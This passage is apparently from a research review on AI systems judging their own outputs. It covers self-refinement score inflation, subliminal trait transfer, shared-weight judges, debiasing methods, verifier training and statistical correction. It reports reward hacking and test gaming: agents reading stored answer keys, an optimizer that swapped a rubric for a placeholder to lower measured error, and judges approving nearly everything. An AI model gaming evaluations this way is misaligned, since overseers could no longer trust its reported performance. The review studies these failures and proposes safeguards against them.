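A generator and judge can share a conversation as well as weights, and the two kinds of sharing need separate tests. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) varied the context while keeping the model's weights fixed. One model played both an author, who revised college application essays, and a judge, who gave comments and a score from 1 to 10. Each of 23 essays went through five rounds of revision, and the author and the judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds. People also scored the essays with the same rubric.

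With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as both author and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores when both roles saw the same number of earlier rounds. When they saw different numbers, the difference between the judge's scores and the human scores was not statistically significant. The amount of context can't explain this, because the inflation appeared when both roles saw one round but not when one of them saw three. A copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only the current essay gave scores close to the human ones throughout. GPT-4 showed the same inflation in a milder form.

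Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge drifted towards the same misreading of the rubric because they were the same model. That may be right, but they never used two different models, so the experiment shows an effect of context, not of shared weights. With only 23 essays in each setting, a difference that was not significant could still be real.

Changing what the author sees is also a problem because it changes the essays as well as the judging. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) avoids this by having judges rate one fixed answer with and without the peer responses that surrounded it, so a systematic difference must come from the judge. Khullar and colleagues made a similar comparison by moving code patches into and out of GPT-5's own turn, and their results support the view that context alone can make a judge more lenient. This matters in practice because a developer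 can remove shared context without finding another model.

### Signals that depend on a common starting point

The best evidence that related models can share something hidden from other models is a 2025 study of subliminal learning by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers with no visible connection to the trait. A "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the trait. This generally happened only if the teacher and student started from the same base model.

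A short calculation explains why the starting point matters. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by a small change Δ, and let J be the matrix that describes how a model's outputs on some inputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step of size η towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is

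η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's weights, or at worst sideways, even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. A student with a different starting point has no such guarantee, because the same change in its weights would mean something else.

Subliminal learning does not yet amount to exploitation of a judge, because the trait passes to the student through training, whereas a frozen judge only reads the generator's text. Cloud and colleagues found that models could not reliably detect the trait by reading the numbers. For a hidden signal to help a generator exploit a frozen judge, it would have to raise the judge's score when the judge reads it, and the generator would have to learn to produce it during training. Subliminal learning does not make either likely. A judge that continues to train on the generator's outputs is more exposed,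 since the generator's errors might pass into it along with ordinary content, but the owl experiments don't show how strong that effect would be.

### Could a shared backbone protect the judge?

Sharing weights might also make exploitation harder. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue this in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* for a system in which one Qwen2.5 7B model has three roles. The Actor translates a planning task from ordinary language into a formal specification. The Judge predicts whether a planning program (the solver) will find a plan that meets it. The Editor repairs specifications that fail. The roles share about 95% of their weights (the backbone), so Zhang and colleagues expect that most changes that help the Actor cheat would also disturb the other two roles.

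They describe the pull towards reward hacking by the gradient

g = ∇J_A − a∇C

where J_A is the Actor's expected reward, C is the true correctness of its output and a is a positive constant. For an update of length 1, the largest gain in reward that correctness doesn't explain is the length of g, counting only the directions in which the update is free to move. If g is equally likely to point in any direction, that gain is on average

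- about σ√P when the Actor is a separate model with P weights
- at most σ√h when the backbone is shared and only h weights belong to the Actor alone

where σ is the typical size of one component of g. In this system about 1.67% of the weights belong to the Actor alone, so sharing would reduce the possible gain by a factor of √(1/0.0167), or nearly 8.

The mathematics is sound, but the theorem's most important assumption excludes the danger in question. For the shared model, the theorem counts only updates that leave the Judge and the Editor unaffected, a restriction that real training doesn't have. An update that makes the Judge score faulty specifications more highly would raise the Actor's reward without improving its work, which is the clearest form of reward hacking. The theorem leaves this update out because it changes the Judge.

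The theorem also assumes that the Judge's and Editor's gradients together cover every direction in the backbone. A training run used about 12,000 solver interactions. If each supplied one gradient for the Judge and one for the Editor, they would cover at most 24,000 of more than 6 billion directions. Zhang and colleagues give a version for incomplete coverage, in which the limit becomes σ√(h + k), where k is the number of uncovered directions. With k in the billions, most of the theorem's protection disappears. Strictly, the assumption concerns an average over all possible examples, but only the examples used can affect training.

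What probably keeps this Judge honest is the solver. The Judge trains on the solver's verdicts about the Actor's latest output, so any drift in its scores meets a correction from outside. The Judge also has limited influence. The Actor's reward is

solver's verdict (0 or 1) + 0.3 × Judge's score

and a faulty specification that fools the Judge completely earns 0.3, less than any specification that the solver accepts. A self-rewarding model has neither safeguard, which may be why freezing the judge helped so much in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

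*SPELL* (2025), which describes a self-play system with a questioner, a responder and a verifier, also points to outside labels as the safeguard. Updating the verifier only on its own majority vote could lead to what the paper calls "verifier self-delusion". To prevent this, the system keeps the verifier's judgments in line with rule-based checks on questions with checkable answers.

Zhang and colleagues report an experiment that seems to support their theorem. On a planning benchmark with disguised names, the shared model solved 71% of the tasks, while three separate 7-billion-parameter models solved none. But the Actor alone also solved none, as did the Actor with the Editor, so the separate models may simply have failed to learn. Showing that they exploited their Judge would require high Judge scores alongside the failures, and the paper doesn't report those scores.

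Another result is more encouraging, although it measures the effect of having a Judge, not of sharing weights with it. When the solver found a plan, the specification misrepresented the original task in 6.4% of cases with the full system and 33.3% without the Judge. A judge trained on outside labels can evidently discourage some shortcuts that the solver would accept.

### A report of more collapse with a different evaluator

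*Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* (Liu, 2026) contradicts most work on self-judging by recommending self-evaluation as a way to reduce the risk. In the main experiment, DeepSeek-chat answered text and visual tasks using one of 11 prompting strategies, such as working step by step. Each strategy had a weight, and those with more weight were sampled more often. An evaluator compared each answer with one written under the step-by-step strategy. The sampled strategy's weight rose by 8% if its answer won and fell by 4% otherwise. The language models themselves did not change.

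Liu measures "collapse" as the standard deviation of the 11 weights divided by their mean. It was 1.46 with GPT-4o as the evaluator and 0.46 when DeepSeek-chat evaluated itself. An evaluator that chose at random gave 0.72.

This measure shows how concentrated the weights became, not whether the answers got worse. If the step-by-step strategy is the best one, a good evaluator should favour it, and a low figure could mean that DeepSeek-chat distinguished poorly between strategies. Liu acknowledges that the measure can't separate deserved concentration from bias. The design also favours the step-by-step strategy by using it as both a candidate and the standard of comparison. When the evaluator compares two step-by-step answers, choosing at random raises the strategy's weight by 2% on average.

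The reported figures are also hard to reconcile with the method. The main experiment lasted 16 rounds. Starting from equal weights, a strategy that came up and won every time would grow by a factor of 1.08¹⁶, or 3.43, and its share would rise from 9.1% to

3.43 / (3.43 + 10) = 25.5%

Liu reports a share of 48.4% for the step-by-step strategy. Reaching that share would take about 29 straight wins, so the experiment must have used more rounds, larger updates or a different starting point than the paper describes.

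The follow-up experiments are larger, but Liu interprets them inconsistently. Liu trained the weights on one type of task and then the other, and measured how far the final weights differed from those trained on the second type alone. The difference was exactly zero in 29 of 30 runs with self-evaluation, which Liu reads as immunity to bias. It was also zero in 7 of 10 runs with another company's evaluator, which Liu reads as collapse onto a single strategy. An exact zero requires two separate runs to end with identical weights, and random sampling of strategies should make that very rare. Without a check of answer quality, these results give no good reason to think that a model is safer as its own judge.

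## Ways to make the judge less dependent on the generator

An unrelated judge may be too expensive or too weak for a task, so developers often have to improve a judge that shares the generator's weights. Different faults need different fixes. A method that stops a judge favouring its own text may not fix its factual mistakes, and correcting its average score doesn't make any single score more accurate.

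### Reducing favouritism

If favouritism corresponds to a direction in the judge's hidden states, researchers can try to cancel it there. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own one-sentence news summaries with GPT-3.5's. A panel of three outside models decided which summary was better. The researchers subtracted the judge's average hidden state on biased votes from its average on unbiased ones, which gave a steering vector v. During new comparisons they added a multiple of v to the hidden state h at one layer:

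h ← h + αv

They also trained a second vector directly to make the judge choose GPT-3.5's summary in cases of strong bias. The table shows the share of votes that each method changed. An ideal method would change 100% in the first column of figures and none in the other two.

| Method | Own summary chosen wrongly | Own summary chosen rightly | GPT-3.5's chosen rightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors named | 97% | 93% | 20% |
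| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Trained vector, authors named | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Trained vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the biased votes, while a written reminder about self-preference reversed none. But the averaged vector seems mostly to have pushed the judge towards GPT-3.5's summary, regardless of which was better. Suppose a judge casts 100 votes, of which 20 wrongly favour its own summary, 40 rightly favour it and 40 rightly favour the other. With authors named, the averaged vector would correct 19 wrong votes but make 45 right ones wrong, leaving 54 right votes, down from 80. Always voting for the other summary would give 60. DPO would give 82, but Barzdukas and colleagues describe training it on all the examples, so its figures may partly reflect memorised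 answers.

The panel's verdicts are also doubtful in the cases that matter most, where the judge had supposedly favoured itself wrongly. People who checked 283 verdicts agreed with 80% overall, but with only 44% in these cases. By the human standard, many of the votes that steering reversed may therefore have been right. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) uses internal directions to switch off a judge's preference for longer answers or for a particular position, but warns that the same directions could also strengthen those biases.

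Yang and colleagues change only the prompt. They pair answers of nearly equal quality, according to scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and count how often a judge chooses its own answer in both orders of presentation. They then subtract how often it chooses a given answer when other models wrote both. For LongCat-Flash-Chat, the most biased of 20 models, the difference was 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias.

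Six of the models judged well when the quality gap was large, picking the better answer in 81% to 87% of pairs, but still favoured their own answers when quality was nearly equal. Yang and colleagues call these models "Machiavellian Judges", although the test does not show that the favouritism is deliberate.

Yang and colleagues have the judge choose between the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take the majority of the five choices. This lowered self-preference by an average of 31.5% on the four most biased models. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference score fell by 70% to about 0.09. The average reduction for the other three works out at 10% to 19%, depending on how the overall figure was calculated. They report that the judges still recognised clearly better answers about as well as before, but the method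 needs more computation. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before choosing sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

If a judge wrongly accepts 14 × 14 = 197, steering, asking separate questions, and disguising the author don't give it any reason to reject the answer. A committee of judges helps only if most of its members don't share the mistake.

### Anchoring the judge to outcomes that can be checked

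Correcting errors that the judge and generator share requires information from outside the model. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes one way to supply it. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, the model compares its own responses in pairs against written rubrics, and its rankings become the training reward. The model also trains on tasks whose outcomes a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and Moonshot uses its latest attempts at them to keep updating the judge.

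This should reduce the danger that Zhu and colleagues found in live judges, because the judge receives fresh corrections as the generator changes. But the corrections cover only checkable tasks, and Moonshot relies on the judge's improvement carrying over to the others. That seems plausible for logic or careful reading, but unit tests can't correct a judge's bias toward flattering prose. Lu's experiments also give reason for caution, because a direction that tracked correctness in mathematics was misleading on questions about films.

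Even on a checkable task, a judge can give the right score for a bad reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, deal with this problem in mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer doesn't show that the argument is sound. Their method has four steps:

1. Mathematicians score a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier learns to list a proof's flaws and predict its score, earning 1 minus the distance between its score and the experts'.
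2. A verifier could earn full marks on a bad proof while inventing the flaws. Experts therefore also grade the verifier's analyses, and a meta-verifier learns from those grades to check whether the flaws exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward is then multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating.
3. The generator writes a proof and an assessment of it. The verifier scores the proof, and the meta-verifier rates the assessment.
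4. As proofs get harder, the system runs many analyses of each one and has the meta-verifier check any flaws they report. Confirmed flaws lower the label, and a proof in which no analysis finds a real flaw gets a 1.

In the third step, the generator's reward for correctly formatted output is

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the assessment. With m = 1, the rewards are:

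| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator always earns a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it, and a still higher one for fixing it. Before this training, the generator tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found errors.

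The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate. This is weak evidence that the analyses improved, because the verifier was trained to get high ratings from that same meta-verifier. Competition results are more convincing. One model wrote and checked the proofs, and human experts graded the ones it had scored highest. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

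The fourth step weakens the grounding in human judgment, because automatic labels entirely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment. But the generator starts each round as a copy of the verifier, so an output with a flaw that neither can detect will be labelled 1.

Later systems keep the outside labels and change how the model uses them. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), a model learns from correctness labels to judge its own current answers, and this training alone improves its answers. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains a verifier using a meta-verifier that compares the verifier's analyses with expert judgments, and accepts a proof only if the verifier accepts it in all eight passes. If each pass independently accepted 60% of wrong proofs and 98%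 of right ones, eight passes would accept under 2% of the wrong proofs and 85% of the right ones. The extra passes would help much less if the same misconception affected all of them.

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had one model both follow instructions and check its responses against a list of requirements, rewarding it for the share it marked as met. Without safeguards, the model's accuracy on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, consistent with what they call "always-yes collapse", in which the judge approves nearly everything. To prevent this, they also train the judge on correctly labelled examples and replayed outputs, and add a penalty for approving requirements indiscriminately.

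### Adjusting the judge's instructions

A cheaper approach is to rewrite the judge's prompt until its scores match a reference. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports six rounds of this with a judge that rated the code in 54 repositories from 1 to 5:

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original criteria | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 44.4% | 0.69 |
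| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Reasoning checks | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for subscriptions left open | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons written before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Only the last change helped. Wahi thinks this is because a model that writes its score first will then justify it, and because a fixed output order works better than advice the model can ignore. That may be right, but the improvement was five repositories over round 5 and only three over the original prompt.

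The calibration also generalised poorly. On the 15 repositories used for tuning, the judge matched 80% of the reference scores. If those 15 are among the 54, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Engineers produced the reference scores for just 15 repositories, and a model tuned to those scores labelled the rest.

Automating the search for a better prompt created new problems. In an early version, an optimising model replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's replies, so it recorded a default score of 3 each time. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken prompt. In another case, agents scored 100% on contract analysis by reading stored answer keys, but 68% when they could not access the files.

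Wahi therefore treats the judge as an adviser whose approval can't override a mechanical check. The safeguards include limits on the size of each edit, test cases hidden from the optimiser, and "canary" cases that no honest attempt can pass, so that a perfect score reveals cheating. Over about fifty iterations, the safeguards blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed a language-model reviewer and then lowered performance, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. *Reward Engine* (2026) similarly tests a reward on counterexamples before use and freezes it during use. Mechanical checks catch only the faults their designers anticipated and can't assess whether an argument is sound.

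### Correcting the average with a few labels

Sometimes a developer needs only an accurate average, for instance to report how often a model is right. Prediction-powered inference combines many cheap self-scores with a few reference labels:

corrected estimate = average self-score on unlabelled outputs + (average label − average self-score on labelled outputs)

Suppose a model gives 10,000 of its outputs an average score of 0.82. It gives another 500 an average of 0.81, but reference labels put their true average at 0.70. The corrected estimate is

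0.82 + (0.70 − 0.81) = 0.71

Both groups must be random samples of the same model's outputs. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work of this kind also assumes that earlier results don't influence which items people compare or label next.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the self-scores a weight λ. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it in a form equivalent to

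average label + λ × (average self-score on unlabelled outputs − average self-score on labelled outputs)

With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 it leaves out the self-scores. A poor judge gets a λ near 0. If the scores in the example are yes-or-no verdicts, a judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones would produce the average of 0.81. The 500 labels alone give a margin of error of 4.0 percentage points, and adding this judge's scores with the best λ, about 0.6, reduces it to 3.4. The 10,000 self-scores therefore reduce the margin only as much as about 200 extra labels would.

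*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) found that labelling 5% of the items in GPQA was enough to rank models with a correlation of 0.77 to the true ranking. The method does not improve selection or training, because every output keeps its original score.

The correction also expires. The −0.11 in the example is the judge's average error on the outputs of one version of the generator. Suppose further training leaves accuracy at 0.70 but moves the generator towards mistakes that the judge accepts, so that it now accepts 80% of wrong answers. The average self-score rises to 0.905, and the old correction turns this into 0.795. The developer would report a gain of more than 8 points that never happened. An alternative, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, works from T and F, the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers:

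(average self-score − F) / (T − F)

With the old rates it gives 0.90, which is even further from the truth, because dividing by a small T − F magnifies any change in the judge's errors.

Fiedler found the same problem when reusing a correction for a different model. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B. But with Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's uncorrected score was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's, and a Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same acceptance rates for both models widened the gap to 33 points. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly ranked Gemma first but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. Mistral Large could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (T − F was only 0.09), and Fiedler advises drawing weaker conclusions when a judge is that poor.

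### A worked audit

Suppose a developer's model answers questions about product manuals. The model also accepts or rejects its own answers, because any other judge would be too expensive for daily use. The developer plans to train the model on these verdicts. The figures in this example are invented.

The developer first draws 500 answers at random. People who can't see the model's verdicts check the answers against the manuals.

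| | Accepted by the model | Rejected by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 350 right answers | 333 | 17 |
| 150 wrong answers | 72 | 78 |

The model gives its own answers an average score of 0.81, while their true accuracy is 0.70. Its verdicts agree with the labels on 411 answers, a fidelity of 82%. If the product will return the highest-scoring of several answers, the developer should also label a sample of these selected answers, because the judge's false positives are likely to be concentrated among them.

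The 48% of wrong answers accepted could mean that the judge is too close to the generator, or just that these errors are hard to spot. To find out, the developer needs a comparison model of similar ability from another company, used once as a generator and once as a judge. People label the comparison model's answers too, until they also have 150 wrong ones. Each judge then assesses both sets of wrong answers:

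| Judge | Accepts the developer's model's wrong answers | Accepts the comparison model's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's model | 48% | 30% |
| Comparison model | 33% | 31% |

The developer's model accepts its own errors 18 percentage points more often than the other model's. The comparison model also accepts the first set 2 points more often, which suggests those errors are slightly harder to catch and leaves 16 points that difficulty doesn't seem to explain. Sampling error is about 15 points if the four rates are independent, so 150 wrong answers per generator are barely enough. A model that was right 95% of the time would need 3,000 labelled answers to yield 150 wrong ones.

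Some of the 16 points may come from the comparison model being lenient towards itself, and the rest could be favouritism or shared error. To tell favouritism from shared error, the developer can adapt Roytburg and colleagues' stricter swap, using cases where both generators gave the same wrong answer. If the developer's model accepts that answer equally often from either source, shared error is more likely, and the remedy is a better check against the manuals. If it accepts its own version more often, asking it about each quality separately may help.

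The developer labels 100 fresh answers before each new round of training. With samples of this size, a fall in fidelity from 82% to below about 74% is unlikely to be due to chance, and in Zhu and colleagues' main experiment a fall of about that size was enough to make training harmful. The developer also needs to track the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, because rising accuracy can hide an increase. A full set of 500 new labels is needed before publishing a corrected average for the trained model, and after any change to the judge's prompt, the way the system selects answers or the mix of questions.

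At each check, the current model also judges the original 500 answers again. This requires no new labels, but those answers must stay out of training. If its verdicts on them have got worse, training has changed the judge, and freezing the judge or shielding it from the updates may help. If those verdicts are as good as before but the model accepts more errors among its new answers, the generator is probably making more of the kinds of error that the judge was already bad at catching. Freezing the judge would not fix this, so the developer should stop training on its verdicts until they have corrected the judge with labels from the new answers or replaced it.
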